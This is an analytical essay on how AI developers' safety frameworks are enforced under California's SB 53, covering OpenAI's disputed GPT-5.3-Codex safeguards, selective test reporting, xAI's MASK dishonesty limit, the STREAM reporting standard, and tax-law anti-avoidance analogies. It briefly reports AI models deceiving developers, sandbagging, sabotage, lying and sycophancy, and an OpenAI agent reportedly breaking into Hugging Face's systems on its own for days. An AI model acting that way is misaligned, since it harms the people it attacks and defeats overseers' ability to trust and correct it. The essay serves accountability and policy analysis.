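OpenAI's case depended on the meaning of a promise, which the company explained only when it released the model in question. It released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. In a passage that METR reproduces, OpenAI promises "robust and effective safeguards" before it releases models at that level. OpenAI is also supposed to apply safeguards against misalignment when it uses a model rated High in cybersecurity on a large scale internally. These protect against a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages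 their work.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the model without those misalignment safeguards, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Its defence was a note in the model's system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any model rated High in cybersecurity needed the safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when that capability came together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

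OpenAI also wrote that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. The company told Nolan that its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the results.

Some of the evidence in the system card supports OpenAI. The model solved none of the realistic multi-stage hacking scenarios it was given by Irregular, an outside security firm. Other evidence counts against OpenAI. OpenAI reported that the model's performance in the company's simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. An improvement does not prove that the model had reached whatever level OpenAI had in mind, which OpenAI had not published.

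OpenAI also handled its uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that capability. Without a robust test, it could not firmly rule out long-range autonomy either, but it treated the absence of evidence as enough to proceed as if the model lacked it. The second judgment meant OpenAI did not need safeguards that it apparently did not have. It monitored its internal use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use.

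Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and said on X that the wording did not look ambiguous. Gallagher reports that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. That seems like good practice, because a company that explains its promise only when it releases the model can choose an interpretation that the model satisfies.

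The law's requirements are less clear. If OpenAI's note materially changed the framework, SB 53 gave the company 30 days to publish the modified version with a justification, but it required no new version if the note only explained what the framework had always meant. Courts often interpret an ambiguous private contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 does not expressly apply that principle to frameworks.

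The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No public ruling has settled the dispute.

The question came up again after the July incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly worked on its own for days to break into Hugging Face's systems. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, reports that Johnston of the Midas Project asked where the misalignment safeguards were now, since these models clearly had long-range autonomy. This is a strong argument about the models used in July, but it does not show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex five months earlier.

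Critics also asked whether the July models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level. A model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not directly answer whether the models met this standard, and said it would publish a technical report after a review.

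Johnston, the company's main critic, thought that a plain reading of the framework put the models at the Critical level, but conceded that the wording left room for dispute about what the company had promised. The framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the ones that the agent exploited may not have included the most severe.

Nolan's February article describes OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding under California law, but the July article calls the Preparedness Framework voluntary. SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it has published to comply with the law, so the company should at least have to identify that document.

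### "Comply or explain" in Britain

SB 53 relies on making companies publish their reasons to discourage them from weakening their frameworks. Britain has taken a similar approach to corporate governance since the early 1990s. Its Corporate Governance Code sets out good practice for company boards, for example that the same person should not be both chair and chief executive. Listed companies can depart from a provision if they explain why. The Financial Reporting Council, a regulator, now writes the code.

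In *Corporate governance in the UK: Is the comply or explain approach working?* (2010), Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud examined 245 large non-financial companies between 1998 and 2004. More companies complied with the UK's corporate governance code over time, but those that didn't often gave standard, uninformative explanations, and in nearly a fifth of cases they gave none. A 2009 study for the European Commission judged more than 60% of explanations under similar codes across the EU insufficient.

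In a related paper, *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All*, however, Arcot and Bruno found that companies that departed from the code for genuine reasons performed better than the others, including those that fully complied. Companies that know their own circumstances can sometimes make better choices than a code prescribes, which is also the main argument for flexible AI frameworks. But companies can treat full compliance as a box to tick, as the Financial Reporting Council itself complained in 2020.

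British companies have two reasons to explain themselves that AI developers lack under SB 53. The first is that someone else wrote the governance code they are judged by. A company that combines the roles of chair and chief executive has to explain the decision even if it has always combined them. Under SB 53, a developer has to justify changes to its own framework, but not a framework that was weak from the start. This gives a cautious lawyer another reason to start with a thin framework, because adding promises later is much easier than removing them.

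The second is that shareholders can vote. When Marks & Spencer made its chief executive, Stuart Rose, executive chairman as well in 2008, it had to defend the decision to investors, and a sizeable minority refused to support it. Readers of an AI developer's justification have no vote, though some can take their business or labour elsewhere. An attorney general can sue if the justification is missing, but the law doesn't make anyone responsible for judging whether a published one is good.

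The EU's Code of Practice is closer to the British model because it provides a shared standard. Under one measure that METR quotes, signatories agree to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They can still choose the tiers, but they cannot satisfy that measure by promising to exercise judgment. SB 53, by contrast, allows companies to use tiers but does not require it.

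### The case for letting companies write their own

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, has argued that SB 53's lack of prescription may be a strength. As Gallagher summarizes it, the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should take the lead. John Bailey takes a similar view in his AEI report.

Anthropic's experience supports them. Its old policy led it to concentrate on preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Karnofsky now suspects this drew effort away from many duller improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack. If specialists inside a leading developer could not choose the right security priorities two years ahead, a legislature would probably have done worse, and a law is harder to revise than a company policy.

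The policy also made Anthropic's models much harder to manipulate into helping with chemical and biological weapons, according to Karnofsky. This required cooperation from teams across the company that had other priorities. A public goal with the leadership's support was enough to get that cooperation without the threat of a fine, at least when the goal was ambitious but achievable.

Self-written frameworks can also provide evidence for later laws. Legislators are more willing to require practices that companies already follow, according to Karnofsky, and METR's comparison can help them find those practices. A legislature that wanted every framework to include capability thresholds could point out that nine of the twelve companies already had them. This could discourage experiments, because a company may make fewer voluntary promises if it expects them to become next year's legal minimum.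 But it would gain if the law then placed the same burdens on its rivals.

Anthropic has asked for more than SB 53 requires. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* called for a minimum set of standards that could change as the science improved. In a later proposal, the company urged Congress not to displace state laws without a rigorous federal regime, and gave catastrophic-risk testing and the licensing of evaluators as examples of what federal law might cover. These requests fit its argument that it cannot bind itself unless its competitors are bound too, and they make it harder to believe that the company simply wants weak rules.

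The speed of technological change is a persuasive argument against a law that prescribes particular tests or safeguards. It is a much weaker argument against a law that requires each company to state a measurable limit, what it will do if a model reaches that limit, and which document contains the binding version. Such a law would have left Anthropic free to choose which security measures to prioritize, but it would have made it harder for OpenAI to wait until it released a model to explain what "High" required.

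Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write the technical standards and suggests following accounting, where an independent board writes them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. This would stop companies from setting their own limits, but it would not end creative compliance, since the accounting board wrote the standard that Lehman used to remove $50 billion from its balance sheet. An AI developer's position relative to a limit is also harder to check than Lehman's cash was, because it depends on a test score, and the developer usually chooses the test and decides how hard to try to bring out the model's full ability.

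## Choosing the tests and reporting the results

SB 53 does not specify which test to use or how to run it. A large developer that summarizes its risk assessments therefore chooses the test, the model version, the effort put into elicitation, the number of attempts, the pass mark and the results to publish. Each choice lets a company mislead readers without writing anything false, as these invented examples show.

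| Choice | True statement | Fact the company leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The model scored below human experts in biology | It scored above them on a more relevant test |
| Version | The model refused every dangerous request | The testers never switched its safeguards off |
| Elicitation | The model could not break into the test network | It had no hacking tools and only ten minutes |
| Attempts | The model never completed the task | The testers tried ten times |
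| Pass mark | The model scored below our limit | The company set the limit after seeing the score |
| Results printed | The model scored 11 out of 40 | It scored higher in nine other runs |

Companies want high scores when they advertise a model, but they usually want low ones when they test for dangerous abilities, because a high score may force them to add safeguards or delay a release. The same choices about how to run a test can push the score in either direction.

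### Which test and which version

Tests of the same subject can support opposite conclusions. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) compares the model with human experts on six biology tests. The model outscored the experts on troubleshooting virology experiments, 61% to 22%, but scored well below them on interpreting figures from biology papers, 34% to 77%. xAI published all six results, but SB 53 does not clearly prevent a company from running only the tests that make its model look weak.

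Even the answer format can affect whether a test shows an improvement. OpenAI gave its o3 model and the older o1 a virology test that asked for one correct answer per question. Both scored 59%, so the new model looked no more capable than the old one. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later gave both models a harder format that required them to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that OpenAI had stated which format it used, and that SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method. There is therefore no sign of bad faith, but few readers would have guessed that the easier format could hide an improvement.

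Developers can also make a model look strong by using well-known tests, whose questions may have leaked into its training data. The Chinese company Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.2 model scored roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best coding model that anyone can download. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on a software engineering test that CAISI wrote itself.

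A company can also test one version of a model and release another. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high ranking for its Llama 4 Maverick model on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta disclosed in a note that it had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was not the version it released. Google's dispute with the Midas Project over the Deep Think update was also about whether tests of one version applied to another.

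For dangerous abilities, the most important difference between versions is whether the safeguards are on. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that a model tested only with its safeguards on can look less dangerous than it will be once someone bypasses them. A company may not know exactly what it tested. xAI admitted in the Grok 4.1 card that an error had limited its earlier tests of harmful requests to the English prompts, although the test set covered six languages.

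### How hard and how often the testers try

A test shows only what a model did with the prompts, tools and time it had. A company that makes little effort to draw out a model's abilities can get a low score from a capable model. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) describes a better practice. The company let the model use tools in tests of dangerous abilities because it expected the model to do better with them.

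The number of attempts matters most when a model succeeds only occasionally. If it succeeds in a fraction *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The middle column of the table gives this chance for a model that succeeds 10% of the time. The last column gives the success rate at which *n* attempts would all fail only 5% of the time, which is roughly the highest rate that is still plausible after *n* failures.

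| Attempts, all failures | Chance of this if the model succeeds 10% of the time | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 30 | 4% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 3% |

If a model has a 10% chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt, a company that stops after ten attempts has about a one-in-three chance of being able to report, truthfully, that the model never succeeded. A hacker who uses the same model 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success. Occasional success is less useful to someone making a biological weapon, because each failed attempt may take weeks of laboratory work.

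More attempts do not make up for poor elicitation. If a model fails a test because it lacks a tool, repeating the test a hundred times will not change the result. A reader needs to know both the number of attempts and the test conditions.

### Testing many versions and reporting the best

Scores also vary by chance, and a company can exploit this by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Suppose it tests ten equally good versions, and each score varies randomly around the true value. On average, the best of the ten scores will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. With two versions the error is about 0.6 standard deviations, and with 27 it is about 2.

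*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few large companies enter many versions of a model under false names, see the scores, and make only one version public. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had ten between January and March.

To measure the effect of luck, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model without telling the site. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points, so a company that entered ten identical copies could expect to gain about 17 points by publishing only the best score.

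The gain is larger when the versions really differ. Two versions of a bigger model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models scored between them. Part of such a gap may be real, and choosing the better of two versions is normal in development. The company can remove the part due to luck by testing the chosen version again on new questions, or it can publish every score so that readers can allow for luck themselves.

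It is unclear how much Meta gained, because Singh and colleagues could not see the private versions' scores. Their simulations don't resolve this, because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. But the experiment with identical copies does not depend on the simulations. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies and had complained that the site showed its models too rarely.

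With dangerous abilities, a company would report the lowest score instead. Suppose the invented company, whose framework sets a limit of 15 usable answers out of 40, has ten versions of a model that would each average 16, which is above the limit. If each version answers a fresh set of 40 questions, its score will vary with a standard deviation of about 3, and the lowest of the ten scores will average about 11. The virologists' report gives a score of 11, and a reader could not tell whether it came from one test or was the lowest of ten.

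### Credit ratings before 2008

Companies that sold mortgage-backed securities before 2008 had a similar opportunity. The seller chose and paid the agencies that rated its securities. It could ask several for a preliminary view, then hire only the most generous, a practice known as rating shopping. Investors saw a genuine rating but not the lower ones the seller had turned down.

The evidence on how much this mattered is mixed. In 2016 Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan reported that, below the top grade of AAA, mortgage securities with one rating lost more than those with several, as we would expect if sellers had hidden bad opinions. But a 2013 study by John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Tang looked at collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are bundles of debt divided into slices by risk. Among the AAA slices, those rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than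 those rated by only one. They also found that the agencies had adjusted their ratings upwards when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

An earlier study of 916 CDOs by Griffin and Tang shows how far a rating agency could relax its own standards. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the CDOs rated AAA met only the agency's default standard for AA, a lower grade. Publishing every agency's opinion would have exposed issuers shopping for favourable ratings, but it would not have helped much if all the agencies had become lenient. The outside firms that AI developers hire to test their models could come under similar pressure to be lenient.

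### xAI's limit on lying

AI developers set most of their own pass marks, and they mostly write them in words rather than numbers. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, compared company frameworks in November 2025 and found that xAI had clearly tied its limits to particular tests, but Anthropic and OpenAI had not. Under the framework that xAI (2025) published on 20 August, the company would release a model only if its dishonesty rate on a benchmark called MASK was below 50%.

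MASK has 1,000 questions. Testers first put the model in a situation where it has a reason to lie, and record its answer. They then ask about the same matter neutrally, to find out what the model believes. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

Six days after publishing the limit, xAI reported a rate of 71.9% for its new coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, and released the model anyway. The company suggested that the rate was high partly because safety training had taught the model to answer every question that showed no clear criminal intent. It was not seriously concerned, because it had built the model for coding and did not expect wide use as a general assistant.

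This explanation is weak. The framework had no exception for coding models, and xAI wrote in the same card that it ran the test because people could use this model for general chat. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts as an agent, as coding models do. The card also doesn't mention the 50% limit, so readers would have to find the framework to know that the model had exceeded it. SB 53 was not yet in force, so xAI had broken only a voluntary policy.

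In November 2025 xAI reported that Grok 4.1 had a lying rate of 49% when it reasons before answering and 46% when it does not. xAI gave no margin of error, but with 1,000 questions it is about three points either way, so the test could not show that the true rate with reasoning was below 50%. xAI wrote that honesty training had reduced the model's lying, but the older Grok 4 had a lower rate, 43%. The rate of sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a user's mistaken suggestion, rose from 7% to 19% with reasoning and 23% without. This increase did not violate xAI's framework, which lists sycophancy as a concern but sets no limit on it.

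Whether a model passes can also depend on its settings. Microsoft's model catalogue page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* reports that the model had a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning on and 63% with it off. A company that published only the first figure would appear to have met a 50% limit.

MASK was also a doubtful choice of test. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, argues that it has almost nothing to do with the risk of a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model. If so, scores of 49% and 71.9% would both be weak evidence about that risk. But xAI had chosen the test itself, and its framework allowed it to switch to a better one instead of keeping the limit and ignoring it.

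xAI (2025) repeated the limit on 30 December in the framework it wrote to comply with SB 53. By then the limit could have had legal force, but the test soon changed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, uses "a modified version of the MASK dataset", and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, published under the company's newer name, lists a test called "MASK-Rectified". There may be good reasons to correct a benchmark, but it is unclear whether a limit of 50% on MASK also applies to a corrected version. Mistakes in reporting add to the difficulty. According to the changelog in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the company corrected its MASK results five days after the card's original date.

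The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June sets no numerical limit on MASK or any other test. xAI promises to release a model only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable", after reviewing risk tiers that the framework does not set out. xAI doesn't say in the framework whether it replaces the December one. If it does, SB 53 required xAI to publish a justification for the change.

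xAI has not said that criticism led it to drop the number, but the change fits the incentive to replace exact promises with vague ones.

### A limit based on perplexity

A limit that several companies share would be harder for one of them to drop, but they would still need a measure they could not easily manipulate. Perplexity is one candidate.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure seems attractive because it is a single number and does not depend on a list of dangerous tasks.

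But reinforcement learning can make a model better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text, so perplexity can miss an increase in ability. Perplexity is also easy to manipulate.

A company could easily game the measure. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 80%, so its perplexity is 1/0.8, or 1.25. The company adds a final step that halves this probability and spreads the difference over thousands of other words. The perplexity doubles to 2.5, so the model appears much less capable. But the correct word is still the model's first choice, so if it always writes its first choice, its answers do not change.

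An agreement could ban that step, but it would also have to specify which text and model version companies use for the measurement, and at what stage of training they take it. Even then, companies could improve their models through reinforcement learning without approaching the limit.

### What a reporting standard asks for

A reporting standard can leave these choices to the company but require it to disclose them. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues designed with advice from 23 experts, does this for tests of chemical and biological abilities. Each of its 28 criteria sets a minimum requirement for half a point and a higher one for a full point. The table matches some of the criteria to the choices a company makes.

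| Choice | What STREAM asks a company to report |
|---|---|
| Test | The threat it relates to, the number and type of questions, an example with an answer, and any departure from the usual method |
| Version | The exact version, and which safeguards were on |
| Elicitation | The techniques, in enough detail to judge the effort |
| Attempts | The number of runs and the uncertainty in the score |
| Pass mark | The scores that would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether the company chose them in advance |
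| Results | Average or maximum scores, results under other conditions, a comparison with human experts, and notable disagreements about what the results mean |

The designers aimed in part to prevent "superficial compliance". They avoided vague questions, such as whether a report describes how the test was developed, because a company can answer them with boilerplate. They preferred questions like whether the report describes the question-writers' experience and says whether anyone independently checked the answers. A careless company would have to do that work or lie about it.

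Reed and colleagues, all three of whom helped to design STREAM, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria that the researchers counted, but none met the other seven. No report gave an example question, fully described the elicitation, or stated what results would have changed the company's conclusion.

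Google and Anthropic left out details that would have changed what readers learned from their test results. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other sources, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and possibly matched them on the rest. Anthropic reported a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example question, so readers could not tell whether the questions required planning or just looking up facts.

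The three companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so the study does not show whether the standard has improved reporting. The more recent *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers many more models in less detail, with about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric, the published results omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer or the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are.

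For 180 pairs of model and test with results from both developers and outsiders, the developers gave none of the basic settings and the outsiders gave about 17% of them. Outsiders rarely check a result, since 98.2% of the pairs in the whole collection had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. Most of these results are for ordinary abilities, and a missing temperature is less serious than a missing number of attempts. But if developers omit even harmless settings, secrecy about dangerous information cannot be the whole explanation.

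STREAM measures how well a company reports a test, not how good the test is, so a company can score well by carefully describing a bad test. It calls for results under other conditions but not for a list of every test the company ran, so a company could run ten tests and publish perfect descriptions of only the three most reassuring.

### Whether detail helps misusers or spoils the tests

The most serious objection to full reporting is that it could help people who want to misuse a model. An example question about a pathogen might contain useful information, and an account of elicitation might teach someone how to get dangerous answers. McCaslin and colleagues also worry about drawing attention to a danger. For example, a terrorist who read that a model gave virologists usable answers would know which model to try.

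STREAM deals with this by letting a company leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, which confirms them in the report. It also accepts example questions with the dangerous parts blacked out. Readers still get most of what they need, because the number of attempts, the pass mark and the date the company set it would not help anyone build a weapon. The attention problem is harder to solve because the score itself causes it. But a company that releases a capable model has already given people a reason to try it.

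Publishing a test's questions can also spoil it, because developers may then train on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores will overstate what models can do. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that this is a reason to hide the questions but not the procedures. In their model, a question is most useful when its difficulty is close to what the best models can manage, and it loses value as developers become familiar with it. Publishing the questions speeds up that loss. Outsiders can still find flaws if the procedures are published. The argument is mostly theoretical, but it fits STREAM, which calls for one example rather than the whole test. Reed and colleagues think a single example carries much less risk.

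Companies also need to change their tests as models improve, which makes it harder to compare reports over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* warns against directly comparing its scores with those in earlier system cards, because the company's datasets and graders change. It handles the problem well by printing new scores for older models beside those for the new one. A company that changed its tests without rescoring older models could hide a decline.

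Requiring companies to publish every result could still discourage testing, because the easiest way to avoid a bad result is to run fewer tests. Lawmakers could prevent this by naming the tests that companies must run, but developers would then train their models for those tests, and the list would soon be out of date. Lawmakers could instead require "adequate" testing, which would stay up to date but leave companies to argue about what "adequate" means.

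## Rules, standards and general anti-avoidance rules

A legislature that wants to stop AI developers from choosing tests that make their models look good can name the required tests, which is a rule, or require "adequate" testing, which is a standard. Tax lawmakers have faced the same choice for about a century. Many countries have also added a general anti-avoidance rule, which denies legal effect to arrangements that fit the words of a law but defeat its purpose.

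### What rules and standards cost

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the two by what they cost. A rule usually costs more to write, because lawmakers have to work out its content in advance. A standard usually costs more to use, because everyone who has to obey it must work out what it means, and so must any court that applies it. A rule is therefore cheaper overall if:

extra cost of writing the rule < number of times people apply it × saving each time

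Suppose a rule costs $2 million more to write than a standard (all figures here are invented). In one case, the rule applies to eight AI developers, which each release five models a year. In the other, it applies to eight million taxpayers, who each file one return.

| | Eight developers | Eight million taxpayers |
|---|---|---|
| Applications a year | 40 | 8 million |
| Saving on each | $10,000 | $20 |
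| Total saving a year | $400,000 | $160 million |
| Time until the rule has paid for itself | 5 years | Less than 5 days |

The answer for the developers depends on how long the rule lasts. If the legislature has to rewrite it every two years, each version costs $2 million and saves only $800,000. Rewriting the taxpayers' rule just as often would hardly matter. Rules for frontier AI would probably need frequent rewriting, since better training methods put most of Anthropic's 2026 models below a threshold California adopted in 2025.

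The calculation so far seems to favour standards for AI, but it leaves out the people who read the disclosures. Suppose 2,000 researchers, officials and customers would each save $500 a year if every company reported the same facts in the same way. The yearly saving would then rise to $1.4 million, and the rule would pay for itself in about 17 months.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with a law if they can cheaply find out what it requires. This matters less for AI developers, who can afford good lawyers, than for ordinary taxpayers. A standard becomes clearer as courts decide cases, but a handful of developers will not produce many cases.

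Kaplow emphasizes that the choice between rules and standards is separate from the choice between simple and complex laws. A duty to state how many times testers ran each test is a very simple rule, while a duty to test "adequately", with twelve factors for a court to weigh, is a complex standard.

### The case for standards

David Weisbach argues in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that adding a vague anti-abuse standard can make tax law simpler. Suppose a short rule taxes most loans correctly but undertaxes an odd kind of loan that one borrower in a thousand uses. Legislators in many areas of law could ignore such a rare mistake, but tax advisers will notice the odd loan and sell it to everyone else. Legislators then have to write a rule for the odd loan, and another for the next variation. Kaplow likewise accepts in *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) that complexity may be unavoidable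 when people devise schemes around simple tax laws. Weisbach would add a standard that denies the tax saving to abusive transactions, so that legislators can leave the short rule alone.

Braithwaite (2002), in *Rules and Principles*, claims that broad principles give more certainty than detailed rules when a matter is complex and changing and large sums are at stake. He accepts the usual objection to standards, that nobody knows in advance what they require, for matters that are simple, stable and not worth much money. On complex matters, rules multiply as firms find gaps and legislators fill them, until it is hard to predict how the rules will apply together. Picciotto reports that Braithwaite called the result "contrived complexity" and wanted tax law to combine binding principles with detailed rules that are not binding. A company that followed the detailed rules but defeated the principle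 would then be breaking the law.

The best evidence for Braithwaite's claim comes from nursing homes. John and Valerie Braithwaite reported in 1995 that Australian inspectors applied 31 broad standards, while American inspectors applied more than 500 federal rules plus state rules. Australian inspectors who rated the same home independently agreed closely, and the Americans were much less consistent. Nobody can check 500 rules in one visit, so each American inspector concentrated on different ones. But the Australian inspectors could walk around the home and talk to residents and staff, whereas most readers of an AI company's report have only the report.

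Other writers support parts of the argument. Raban (2024), in *The Fallacy of Legal Certainty*, disputes that precise rules are more predictable than words like "reasonable". Duff, in *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance*, agrees with Braithwaite that combining rules with statements of principle can make tax law simpler and more certain.

The EU's rules on AI come close to Braithwaite's design because they pair the AI Act's broad, binding duties with a more detailed but voluntary Code of Practice.

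### The case for rules

Specific rules give companies notice of what they must do, and a long-standing objection to general anti-avoidance rules is that they do not. Prebble and Prebble, in *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance*, ask whether such rules are compatible with the rule of law. They start from the jurist A. V. Dicey, who contrasted the supremacy of regular law with "the influence of arbitrary power". The objection is more serious for American disclosure laws, because they compel speech and must therefore also comply with the First Amendment.

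Rules also make it easier to treat companies equally. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is the same for OpenAI and xAI, whoever the attorney general is. But two officials could easily disagree about whether a summary was adequate, and a company with political influence has more to gain from lobbying an official who must use judgment.

Weak regulators may be able to enforce rules but not standards. An official with no technical training can see that a filing gives no date for when the company collected its data. To prove that a summary of biology tests was inadequate, the state would need experts and the will to fight a rich company over what "adequate" means. Ford concludes in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* that the crisis showed the risks of regulating by principle without an effective regulator, but thinks a rush to write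 more rules would have been the wrong response.

An accounting experiment suggests that managers are less likely to hide debt under a vague standard. Christopher Agoglia, Timothy Doupnik and George Tsakumis (2011) asked experienced finance managers to classify a lease for an imaginary company. Treating it as an ordinary rental would keep the debt off the balance sheet. Some managers applied a standard with numerical thresholds, like the American rule at the time that treated a lease as a purchase on credit if it covered at least 75% of the asset's life. Others applied a version without the numbers and had to judge whether the lease covered the "major part" of that life. Managers who had the numbers were more likely to choose the treatment that hid the debt. A second experiment suggested that this was because managers using the vaguer standard worried more that regulators or courts would second-guess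 them.

That explanation limits the result, because managers won't worry about being second-guessed if it's unlikely to happen. Changing the wording of a standard may also do less than the result suggests. In an earlier experiment by Andrew Cuccia, Karl Hackenbrack and Mark Nelson (1995), tax practitioners whose client wanted an aggressive position read a vague standard loosely. When the researchers tightened the standard, practitioners were about as aggressive as before, because they interpreted the supporting evidence more generously instead. AI developers could do the same, since they judge most of the evidence about their own models.

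### Gregory and the economic substance test

American courts began to tax the substance of transactions long before Congress told them to. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held shares in Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the money, but she would have owed tax on a dividend if her company had given them to her directly. Instead, she founded a new company, Averill, and had her first company transfer the shares to it. Six days after founding Averill, she dissolved it and received the shares. The tax code exempted distributions that were part of a corporate "reorganization", and each step fitted the definition. Gregory sold the shares for about $133,000 and reported a capital gain, which was taxed at a lower rate.

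In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the Supreme Court disregarded the Averill Corporation because it had done no business and was never meant to do any. The Court therefore taxed Evelyn Gregory as if she had received a dividend.

Later courts developed this idea into several anti-abuse doctrines, and scholars disagree about how well these work. *Corporate Shams*, an empirical study in the *New York University Law Review*, concludes that more than a century of court opinions, taken together, show where legal planning becomes abuse. Choi, in *The substantive canons of tax law*, argues that the doctrines produce inconsistent results. Judges applying them are traditionally supposed to weigh the facts of a case and ignore the particular tax law at issue, but some judges consider that law anyway.

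Whether a court finds that a trade has economic substance can depend on whether it counts foreign tax as a cost. In 1992 the computer company Compaq bought shares in Royal Dutch Petroleum just before they paid a dividend and sold them just after, all in little more than an hour. It received a dividend of about $22.5 million and lost about $20.6 million on the shares and fees, leaving a profit of $1.9 million. But the Netherlands withheld $3.4 million of the dividend as tax, which turned the profit into a loss of $1.5 million. The trade was still worthwhile because Compaq claimed the Dutch tax as a credit in the United States and set the loss on the shares against other gains. The Tax Court counted the Dutch tax as a cost and held that the trade had no economic substance. In 2001 an appeals court ruled for Compaq after leaving the tax out of the calculation.

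Congress wrote the economic substance test into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction now has economic substance only if it passes both parts of the test:

- It changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from its effect on federal income tax.
- The taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, apart from that effect.

A taxpayer who fails the test owes the tax and a penalty of 20% of the underpayment, or 40% if the tax return did not adequately disclose the transaction. Regan (2014) explains in *Tax Advisors and Conflicted Citizens* that a tax lawyer's opinion can normally protect a taxpayer from a penalty. Congress removed that protection here, so a company cannot escape the penalty by finding a lawyer to approve the scheme.

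There is little evidence of how much the 2010 law deterred aggressive tax schemes. Congress left the courts to decide when the doctrine is relevant. From 2011 to 2022, IRS examiners needed a senior official's approval to propose the penalty, and they seldom proposed it. The law may have deterred some companies, but nobody can count the schemes they abandoned.

### The UK's general anti-avoidance rule

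The UK adopted a general anti-avoidance rule, or GAAR, in 2013. It applies to arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" under the relevant tax provisions. Under this "double reasonableness" test, the tax authority, HMRC, has to show that nobody could reasonably consider the scheme reasonable. If 90 sensible advisers would condemn a scheme and ten would sensibly defend it, the rule does not apply.

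HMRC must also take each case to an independent panel before it uses the rule, and a court has to consider the panel's opinion. In its first opinion, published in 2017, the panel found that a scheme for rewarding employees with gold bullion was unreasonable. A penalty of 60% of the tax at stake has applied to most new arrangements since 2016.

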